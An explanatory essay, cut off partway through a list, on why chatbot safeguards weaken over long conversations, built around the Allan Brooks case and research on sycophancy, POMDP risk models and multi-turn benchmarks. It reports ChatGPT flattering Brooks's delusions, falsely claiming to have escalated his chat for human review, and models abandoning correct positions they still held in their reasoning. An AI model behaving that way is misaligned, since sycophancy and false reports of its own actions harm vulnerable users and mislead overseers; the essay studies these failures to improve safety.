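# Keeping chatbots safe over long conversations, especially with vulnerable users

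## What changes during a long conversation

A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict which words come next. Most people use chatbots for short exchanges, but some conversations last for weeks, and people bring personal matters to them, such as a divorce, a bereavement or a theory they have told nobody else. Many of the safety measures around chatbots judge one reply at a time. In a long conversation, they can miss how the model's replies shift as the preceding text grows, and how the person reading them changes. The transcript of one Canadian man's conversation in May 2025 shows both changes.

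### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for a few years to write emails, find recipes and, after his marriage broke up in 2022, sort through his feelings. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his youngest son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. When he remarked that mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts only 36 messages between Brooks's first question about pi and ChatGPT telling him that he had "pierced the veil".

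Brooks's theory held that numbers change over time. Within days ChatGPT was describing it as a patentable invention, then as a way to break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and later as a way to decode signals from space. At ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. ChatGPT reassured him every time. The reporters counted more than 5,000 exchanges and 300 hours of conversation over 21 days (19 according to Milton). Brooks typed about 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced over a million. Brooks stopped believing the theory on 24 May, when he described it as a hypothetical to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the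 chance of its being true close to zero.

For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) went through the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He found that ChatGPT had built up Brooks's delusions of grandeur for nearly a month, and that it continued to make false statements after Brooks had seen through them. When Brooks typed that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI immediately, ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later it added that the session had produced "multiple critical flags" and was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review, and it cannot see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Adler had worked at the company for four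 years, but he found the claims convincing enough to ask. When Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

Adler also looked at what OpenAI could have detected. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads text and returns a label or a score, such as the likelihood that a message encourages self-harm. The company running the chatbot can use the result to block a reply or call in a human reviewer. OpenAI had developed a set of classifiers with MIT and published them, and Adler ran them on a sample of about 200 messages from the Brooks transcript. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that they marked over 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and over 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s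 study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress.

Adler applied the classifiers after the event, so his result does not show that anyone at OpenAI saw warnings in May 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and MIT researchers, describes a first version with 25 classifiers. Some score a whole conversation for signs such as loneliness, and others score only the user's messages or only the assistant's. The researchers expected occasional mistakes and meant the scores as statistics about patterns of use, not as precise measures of any single exchange. How much the 85% figure means also depends on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary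 conversations, and on how well about 200 messages represent more than 5,000 exchanges. Still, a rate that high in a sample would have been reason enough to look at the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI had the tools to get that result.

### How earlier turns shape the next reply

At each turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it, the software assembles a context from the developer's instructions, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, any stored memories, and the new message. The language model processes this whole context afresh to compute its reply, and keeps no running impression of the user between turns. Its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout the conversation.

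The text, however, is different. After a week of replies that treat a theory as revolutionary, the context consists largely of such replies, and the most likely next reply is another one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to the scene they find themselves in. To test the idea, the New York Times reporters gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked each for the next reply. At every point tested, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. When given the message in which Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

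Gemini went along with the theory when it read the conversation, but rejected it when Brooks described the theory from scratch. DT Next attributes the rejection to the fresh start. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Milton reports that Brooks had consulted Gemini once before, earlier in May, and its answer was that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. Brooks later realised that his wording had been leading. A clean context removes the accumulated story, but a user who still believes it can reintroduce it in a single message.

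Stored memory makes it harder to start a chat with a clean context. In early 2025 (February according to DT Next, April according to Milton), OpenAI introduced a feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT carry details from earlier chats into new ones. Toner points out that a new chat therefore may not be a fresh start. Milton writes that Brooks was unwittingly training ChatGPT to suit him. That describes the effect correctly, but "training" is imprecise because memory adds to the model's input without changing its parameters. Reports of delusional chats seemed to increase at about the time the feature arrived. Memory may have contributed, but ChatGPT was also changing in other ways that spring.

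One of those changes involved post-training, in which developers turn a model that will continue any kind of text into an assistant. They show it examples of good replies and adjust its parameters so that replies with high scores become more likely. Some of the scores come from people, who tend to like praise. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update so flattering that the company withdrew it four days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who rates a reply seconds after reading it cannot report how a month of such replies will affect him. Brooks asked about pi a week after the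 withdrawal, so he was talking to the version OpenAI had restored, which was still sycophantic.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

Post-training also teaches a model safe behaviour, such as answering a mention of suicide with sympathy and a hotline number. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that "these safeguards can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that violates the safeguards.

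Since the parameters do not change during a conversation, "degrade" must mean that the training has less influence on the replies as the context gets longer. OpenAI's post gives no failure rate and no length at which the trouble begins, but it is still worth taking seriously because a company has little reason to disclose a weakness in its main product. The post also acknowledges that some content got past OpenAI's blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. OpenAI has since claimed better results. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer and harder conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates to address risk that emerges over time.

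### What the system can see

A chatbot's operator can store and score every reply in a conversation and compare the hundredth with the first. If the replies drift from sober explanation to flattery without anyone noticing, it is because the operator hasn't set up that comparison.

The system can learn about the user's condition only from what the user types and a few traces, such as the time and length of each session. During those weeks Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. His work suffered. He checked for a black van through the curtains before going out, and his youngest son told him tearfully, "I hate pi." Some of this did reach the chat. Brooks typed that he needed human help and that he had lost his mind. He also typed that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur, "So I'm downplaying it to him now." That last message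 was about as clear a warning as a chatbot is likely to get. It also showed that Brooks was downplaying his condition to someone close to him, and another user might do the same with the chatbot.

Even reading the whole chat would not have settled what state Brooks was in. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of it and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, which Brooks disputes. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Since a psychiatrist who read the transcript and a therapist who met him could differ this much, a classifier's output is at best a probability. ChatGPT's replies addressed his distress only after he had seen through the illusion and written that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse".

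### Safe replies and safe trajectories

"Safe" can describe a single reply or a trajectory, which is the whole course of a conversation or of a relationship that spans many conversations. A reply is safe if it meets a written standard, given what the model has read. For example, it must not give instructions for self-harm or endorse a plan to hurt someone. A trajectory is safe if its replies together keep the person's risk of serious harm low, including harm from not getting help.

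A chatbot whose individual replies are almost always safe can still cause serious harm over a long conversation, partly because small risks accumulate. If each reply has a small and independent chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such reply in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in ten thousand and *n* at 5,000, about the number of exchanges Brooks had, the result is 39%. These figures are only illustrative. Real replies are not independent, because each one becomes part of the context for the next, so one failure tends to lead to others.

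The other part comes from ordinary replies. Many of those Brooks received would pass a reasonable check if a reviewer saw them alone. It is kind to call a layman's remark insightful, and fair to tell a man who left school early that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. When Brooks said his brother was alarmed, ChatGPT sympathised and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. A reviewer who saw only that offer might take it for good advice about a family quarrel, but in the full conversation it helped Brooks disregard one of the few people who had told him to stop.

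Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, describe mental health risk in chatbot use as something that develops over time, and they call for tests that reflect this. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, conclude from earlier research that psychological risk often builds up over many turns and that checks on single responses can miss it. Their own data are 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about AI risks and chatbot addiction. These posts are users' accounts of themselves and can't establish how often risk builds up this way.

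A trajectory standard is harder to apply than a reply standard. A reviewer can check a reply against a rule, but judging a trajectory means estimating how the same person would have fared with different replies, which nobody can observe for a single user. People get better or worse for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

### Who is vulnerable, and when

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, distress or isolation makes certain replies more likely to harm them. Some people are vulnerable long-term. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, and its safety filters did not prompt him to seek help until later in the exchange. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

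Other users are vulnerable for only a few days. The clinical report *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of mania or psychosis, and who understood how language models work. She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, and tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The report presents her case as new-onset psychosis associated with AI. Because she had also lost sleep, been bereaved and been prescribed a stimulant, this single case cannot show how much the chatbot contributed. It does show why a user's medical history, even if the system had it, would be a poor guide to their condition in a particular week.

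Researchers disagree about how far the danger extends beyond people who were already at risk. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report, summarises a *Lancet Psychiatry* review in which the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin examined 20 media accounts. He concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions, especially in users already vulnerable to psychosis, and that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. In the same report, the psychosis researcher Kwame McKenzie suggests that people in the early stages may be most exposed, but adds that many people with pre-psychotic thinking never develop psychosis. Vasan thinks nobody is free from risk. The disagreement matters less to designers than it seems to, because users seldom disclose a vulnerability and may not know they have one.

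Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate is the company's own, and Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them.

A chatbot that refuses any conversation that turns to distress or strange beliefs also harms people. Zhu and colleagues cite emerging evidence that abrupt refusals cause distress, and an isolated person may have nobody else to talk to. In *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points to a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, unprompted, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The data are weak evidence about current models because they are self-reported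 and date from late 2021, before the present kind of chatbot existed, but they are still a reason not to assume that refusals are harmless.

If the chatbot had given only a refusal on the night Brooks typed that he needed human help, it would have passed most checks that assess one reply at a time, but left him alone with his theory. He probably needed to be told plainly that the mathematics was unsound and referred to someone who could confirm it. Referring him to other people might not have been enough, because he had already shown screenshots to four old friends, and they were enthusiastic.

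## The conversation as a decision problem with a hidden state

A doctor adjusting a patient's medication can observe the symptoms but not the disease itself. She has to choose a treatment anyway, and the treatment changes the disease she must judge at the next visit. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A textbook chapter, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), lists medical treatment planning and spoken dialogue systems among the uses of POMDPs.

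A chatbot in a long conversation is in much the same position as the doctor. Its replies can affect the user's condition, and the user's next message only partly reveals that condition. A POMDP expresses the goal "keep the risk of serious harm low" as a quantity that a program can calculate, but the accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities used.

### The parts of the model

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, build a POMDP of the relationship between a user and a chatbot. The hidden state, *z*, is the stage that the relationship has reached:

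- Stage 0: the user treats the chatbot as a tool.
- Stage 1: the user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
- Stage 2: the user adapts their own behaviour to the social role it seems to play.
- Stage 3: the user's emotional attachment to it extends into daily life.
- Stage 4: it displaces the user's human relationships.

The scale comes from *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) and its work on what they call "harm creep". In their account, this harm grows out of the use the company intended, not a malfunction, and gets worse as the user becomes more attached.

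The action, *a*, is the type of reply. Picano and Niyato allow five types, from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user towards other people. After each reply the user may move to another stage. The transition probability *P*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) is the chance that a user in stage *z* who receives a reply of type *a* will be in stage *z*′ at the next turn. The new stage is hidden from the system, which receives only an observation, *o*, made up of cues in the user's next message, such as a remark about the chatbot's feelings. *O*(*o* | *z*) is the probability of those cues from a user in stage *z*. Each type of reply also has a usefulness score, because otherwise the safest policy would be to turn every user away.

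From turn to turn the system carries a belief, *b*(*z*), which is its probability for each stage given everything so far. After a reply and the next message, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b*′(*z*′) = *O*(*o* | *z*′) × Σ *P*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) *b*(*z*) / *N*

The sum over all stages *z* gives the probability that the user is in each stage after the reply but before the next message. Multiplying by *O* then gives more weight to the stages in which that kind of message is common. *N* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

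### Updating the belief

A smaller example with made-up numbers shows what the rule does. Suppose users are in one of two states, dependent on the chatbot or not dependent, and 5% are dependent. A certain cue, such as a remark that nobody else understands them, appears in 60% of dependent users' messages and 10% of other users' messages. Assume for now that the chatbot's replies have no effect.

A user sends a message that contains the cue. Of the 1,000 users, 30 dependent ones and 95 others would send such a message, so the probability that this user is dependent is 30 out of 125, or 24%. If the next message also contains the cue, the probability rises to about 65%, because 18 dependent users and nine or ten others would send both messages. If the next message lacks the cue, the probability falls to 12%.

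A filter that checks only the latest message starts again from 5% each time, so it is at 24% after the first message and still at 24% after the hundredth. If the operator has decided to step in when the probability passes 50%, the filter will never reach that threshold, even though the system that carries its estimate forward passes it after two messages.

The 65% figure assumes that once the state is known, one message gives no further information about the next. People's writing habits make that doubtful. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which also treats chat as a POMDP, points out that users with identical goals may write very differently. Someone who is effusive with everyone could produce the cue in message after message without being dependent. In the extreme case, where a user who writes this way once always does, the second message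 adds no information and the estimate should stay at 24%. A system that counts every cue as new evidence will become too confident about such people, and the error grows with the length of the conversation.

### Replies that change the state

The chatbot's replies can also change whether a user is dependent. After the first cue, the belief that the user is dependent is 24%, and the chatbot can reply in one of two ways, again with invented probabilities. A reply that presents the chatbot as the user's closest confidant makes 10% of non-dependent users dependent by the next message, and no dependent users recover. A protective reply, which suggests talking to a friend, makes only 1% of non-dependent users dependent, and 10% of dependent users recover.

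Before the user writes again, the probability of dependence is 32% after the confidant reply and 22% after the protective one. If the next message contains the cue, these rise to 73% and 63%. The user's two messages are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the user's side of the conversation would give both users the same score and be wrong about at least one of them.

Other researchers have used POMDPs to help chatbots find out what people want. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization*, the hidden state includes a goal that stays fixed while the chatbot works it out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's intent changes from turn to turn, and the benchmark scores only whether the final answer is right. A chatbot that misreads a request can ask again and lose a little time, but if it misjudges a user's dependence, a reply based on that mistake may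 increase the dependence.

### From risk per turn to risk per conversation

A 1% risk of serious harm on each turn becomes a risk of about 39% over 50 turns, according to the formula used earlier for the Brooks conversation. That formula applies only if the turns are independent, and in a POMDP they aren't, because the hidden state carries over from one turn to the next.

Dependence between turns can raise or lower the share of conversations with at least one failure. If we know only that 1% of conversations fail on any given turn, the share that fail at least once in 50 turns could be anywhere from 1%, if the same conversations fail every time, to 50%, if no conversation fails twice.

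Suppose that one user in ten faces a 10% risk of harm on every turn and the rest face none. The average is still 1% a turn, but after 50 turns only about 10% of users have come to harm, much less than the 39% expected if every user faced a 1% risk. That total might reassure an operator, but for a user in the exposed tenth the risk is over 99%. Averages like this hide vulnerable users, who are the most likely to face an unusually high risk on every turn.

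The risk of harm on each turn can also grow because of what happened in earlier turns. If it starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per turn, it is still below 6% at turn 50, but the chance of harm at some point in those 50 turns is 83%.

There is some evidence for growth of this kind. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a workshop paper, proposes that a system's actions can lead into risky states that make further risky actions more likely, and reports finding this effect in a task inspired by traffic monitoring. That task is very different from a personal conversation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their model, a delusional message from either side raises the odds of more such messages. The effect fades over the following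 turns, but if another delusional message arrives before it has gone, the two effects add up. Mehta and colleagues say that this pattern in the order of messages cannot prove cause. Even so, it makes the independent-turns formula a poor forecast for people like these, as would be a failure rate measured on opening messages.

### A bound on ever reaching harm

A conventional safeguard limits the risk of the next step: send no reply with more than, say, a 1% chance of leading straight to harm. Picano and Niyato put the limit on a stretch of conversation. They mark some stages as harmful, look ahead a fixed number of turns, *L*, and require that

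Pr(no harmful stage at any turn from *t* to *t* + *L*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is the largest risk the operator will accept. The word "any" means that a user who reaches a harmful stage and later recovers still counts as harmed. Because nobody knows exactly how a given person will react, they calculate the probability under several candidate models of the user and apply the limit to the worst result.

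The two kinds of limit can permit different replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user is at stage 1 and only stage 4 is harmful. Each companionable reply has a 10% chance of moving the user up one stage, each plain reply has a 2% chance, and nobody moves down. Stage 4 is three steps away, so neither reply can cause harm on the next turn, and a next-turn rule permits both. Over 30 turns, however, the chance of reaching stage 4 is 59% with companionable replies and 2% with plain ones. The next-turn rule distinguishes between them only once the user reaches stage 3, when the attachment already extends into daily life. A stricter rule against any upward step would distinguish between them earlier, but it would also forbid ordinary warmth towards people who would never do more than give the chatbot a name.

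Risk still accumulates when a system looks ahead, because the horizon has to end somewhere. Picano and Niyato use a horizon of eight turns and, in their main comparisons, a *δ* of 5%. A system that took the full 5% risk in each of six successive eight-turn stretches would have a 26% chance of reaching harm within 48 turns. Brooks's conversation was about a hundred times as long. For a relationship that lasts months, an operator would need either a much longer horizon or a much smaller *δ*, and a longer horizon makes errors in the transition probabilities matter more.

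### Whether relationships have ordered stages

The five stages are ordered, and the calculations use that order. To make their safety check quick enough to run, Picano and Niyato assume that starting from a higher stage never lowers the chance of being beyond any given stage at the next turn. This assumption would fail if people at stage 3 sometimes became alarmed by their attachment and pulled back more sharply than people at stage 2. That is plausible, because *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes emotional discomfort that may become more pronounced as the relationship goes on.

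Researchers have long described human relationships in stages. The same work interprets users' accounts of AI companions with Knapp's model, in which people grow closer in five stages (initiating, experimenting, intensifying, integrating and bonding) and separate in five others, from differentiating to terminating. Because the model guided the interpretation, the findings do not test whether users pass through the stages in that order. Unlike the five-stage scale, Knapp's model has separate stages for decline. In Picano and Niyato's simulation, a recovering user steps back to the previous stage. But someone who has stopped seeing friends and then tires of the chatbot hasn't returned to stage 3 in any useful sense, because they are still without those friends.

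Other descriptions have no order. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports a scheme with four types of relationship, any of which a user could begin in: functional, aspiring (seeking growth), committed and replacement. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 12 transcripts chosen for signs of relational harm and found that seeing the chatbot as a genuine companion, confiding in it and depending on it emotionally may occur together. On the ladder, these would belong to different rungs. A sample this small and selective can't refute the idea of stages, but it doesn't support it either. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, calls why and how such relationships form "underexplored".

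No public dataset labels messages by stage, so Picano and Niyato had a language model write 1,500 messages for stages they had already specified. A program can learn to sort such messages quite well even if no real person has ever progressed through those stages. Picano and Niyato acknowledge that the dynamics still need testing on records of real users over time.

### Who decides what counts as harm

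Picano and Niyato's simulation counts only stage 4 as harmful, for every user. Someone whose attachment to a chatbot affects all of their daily life is therefore still "safe". Lowering the threshold to stage 3 would raise the 59% in the example above to 82% for the same conversation. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts, proposes a definition of relational harm that lends some support to the lower threshold. It includes damage to a person's relationships and to their capacity for having them, and that capacity could suffer well before any friendship ends.

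Stage 4 has its own difficulty because "displacement" compares the user's life with the one they would have had without the chatbot. In the blog post *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, benmtappin (2026) argues that researchers measuring the harm from adopting sycophantic AI must compare the AI with whatever it replaces. A housebound widower who talks to nobody else may write much the same messages as a student who has dropped her friends, although the chatbot may have displaced a good deal in her life and nothing in his.

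The operator would normally choose the threshold, along with *δ* and the usefulness scores. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) objects when institutions that design for engagement also present themselves as the authorities on when attachment has gone too far. The usefulness scores leave considerable room for that conflict of interest. Picano and Niyato's simulation assumes a usefulness of 1.00 for reinforcing companionship and 0.25 for redirecting the user to other people. These values are defensible if usefulness means what pleases the user now, but a company that earns more from longer conversations would have its own reasons to choose similar ones.

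Maeda and Buening would go further, criticising the habit of treating these harms as a technical optimisation problem. They suggest that safety work which gives a chatbot a more caring personality may deepen the attachment it is meant to limit. They still leave room for technical measures, and ask for safety interventions that take "harm creep" into account, alongside external monitoring of companies. The POMDP puts their concept of harm creep into an optimisation problem despite their criticism, but it could help such monitors. It requires an operator to write down a threshold and an acceptable risk, and an outsider can dispute a number more easily than a promise to care about users' well-being.

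### What a handful of states leaves out

"Markov" in the model's name refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the reply, not on how the user got there. Someone who reached stage 3 yesterday and someone who has been there for a year have the same chance of moving on, unless the model treats them as different kinds of user. Picano and Niyato allow for this by giving each user a profile of how susceptible they are and how readily they recover. The profile stays fixed during the conversation, so the sleep-deprived medical professional described earlier would have kept whatever profile she had when rested.

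Brooks is an awkward case for a different reason. He still saw friends and family, and his trouble was chiefly a belief about mathematics, which a scale of attachment to a chatbot doesn't measure. Mehta and colleagues model delusion with running totals rather than stages. The totals track how strongly earlier messages from each side are pushing the next one towards delusion, and they can take any value.

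In principle, the solution is to include more in the state. With five stages and five types of reply, the model needs 125 transition probabilities. Adding four levels of belief in a delusion, and whether the user is sleeping, makes 40 states and 8,000 probabilities, before allowing for differences between people. Even the small model relies partly on guesses. Picano and Niyato set the chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply at 6%, adjusted for the user's susceptibility, because the literature reports no figure. At 6%, the average wait for a step up, ignoring recovery, is about 17 turns, which some users reach in an evening. They set the chance of stepping back down at one in eight, based on an estimate by Mehta and colleagues of how long influence persists in delusional conversations. That estimate comes from labels on the content of messages. People can stop writing about a belief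 long before they stop holding it, and neither duration shows how long it takes to give up a companion.

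## How the model's behaviour shifts as the context grows

A language model computes its reply from the context, so the same model may challenge a false belief on the second turn and endorse it on the twentieth. A POMDP treats the type of reply as an action the system chooses, but an operator who wants a protective reply on the twentieth turn may not get one.

As the Brooks case suggested, a model tends to write replies that resemble its earlier ones, and stored memories can extend that effect to new chats. The developer's instructions may also lose influence, since they stay the same length while everything after them grows.

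### Building on earlier mistakes

The influence of a model's own earlier replies is easiest to see in tasks that have a right answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took instructions from standard tests of programming, arithmetic and other skills and cut each into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

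Laban and Hayashi found that, across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. The models often proposed a full answer too early and then relied on it too heavily as new information came in.

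Reminders helped only in part. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59% when the pieces came one at a time and 91% when they came together in a single message. When the simulated user ended the piecemeal conversation by restating every piece, GPT-4o reached 77%. It then had all the information in one place, as in the single message, so the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own wrong answers, probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

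*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, attributing the failures to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. It objects that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. The objection is fair for users who want a working program, but a user who shares the model's mistake, as Brooks did, won't correct it either. The 15 models tested are also old by now, although *Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (Hakkani-Tür, 2026) still lists getting lost in long conversations among the hard problems.

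The developer's instructions seem to lose some influence as the context grows. For each word it produces, a model gives different weights to different parts of its context, a step called attention. The weights add up to one, so a longer context spreads the same total over more text. A 500-word set of instructions makes up half of a 1,000-word context but only 0.5% of a 100,000-word one. Attention doesn't simply follow length, so the instructions need not lose influence in that proportion. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models strayed within a few turns from a character set by their instructions, as attention to those instructions declined.

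### Giving way to the user

In a personal conversation, the pressure often comes from the user. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for a mistaken view for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the model's last reply. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The other half asked for advice on the basis of a stereotype. An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against a written standard, recorded a collapse when the model asserted the false view as a general truth in its own voice. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

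The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed.

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

A five-turn test would clearly have missed many of these failures. But the figures are running totals, which can only rise, so they don't show whether a model becomes easier to sway as the argument goes on. For that, the relevant measure is the collapse rate among conversations in which the model has held out so far. When Claude Sonnet 5 faced a false fact, 34% of the conversations still holding at turn 5 collapsed by turn 10. The rate fell to 21% over the next five turns, and to about 7% in each of the two five-turn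 stretches after that. It also falls for the other models, apart from a late rise for GPT-5.6 Terra. Perhaps a model that has held its position for ten turns keeps holding it because its context is full of firm replies. Or perhaps the conversations about the questions on which it was weakest had already collapsed.

Few of the collapses happened because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. For the models whose reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its reply) were available, the trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreeing a lie in its trace and planned to add a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. A safeguard that tests a model's knowledge would miss failures like this one.

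The model weakened its position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic and 22% of plain disagreements. Because the simulated user chose its tactic after reading the model's last reply, it may have used emotion more often when the model was already wavering. Still, the pattern is worrying for distressed users, who may write emotionally without trying to persuade the model.

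Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, and Brooks did nearly the opposite by repeatedly asking whether he was deluded. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used conversations meant to be closer to everyday ones, with five user messages and five replies. It scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge the user's feelings. With an ordinary system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), eight current models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios written to provoke it, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends.

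Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would already put 80% of failures there. Their simulated users also press harder as the conversation goes on, so it is impossible to tell how much of any increase is due to length alone.

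A system prompt that told models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27% to 3%. But in scenarios designed to test how the model handled users' disclosures, the prompt also raised the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented them from 1% to 16%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this share rose from 6% to 42%. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and five replies are too few to show whether its effect would last for hundreds of turns.

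### Stated views and actions

A model's answers can change even when nobody is trying to change them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, let text accumulate in the context, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 55% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 25%. Reading long political texts changed 27% of Grok 4's answers to political questions and 14% of GPT-5's. The shifts were mostly smaller when the models did their own web research.

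A model ought to respond to good arguments, so a change in its views isn't necessarily for the worse. But an operator who has tested a model's answers at the start of a conversation can't assume they will stay the same later.

Geng and colleagues also set tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a view. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, their stated views changed early and then settled, but their choices of action kept changing over ten rounds. Hakkani-Tür describes a similar pattern in persuasion tests between models, where influence usually peaks in the first two turns but agreement keeps rising. A model's stated views after a few turns may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later.

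### The Assistant Axis

By the time a reply shows that a model has shifted, the user has usually read it. Lu and colleagues looked for the shift inside the model, in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next word. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found a direction in these numbers that separates the trained assistant from other characters:

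1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, and had the model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. An LLM judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
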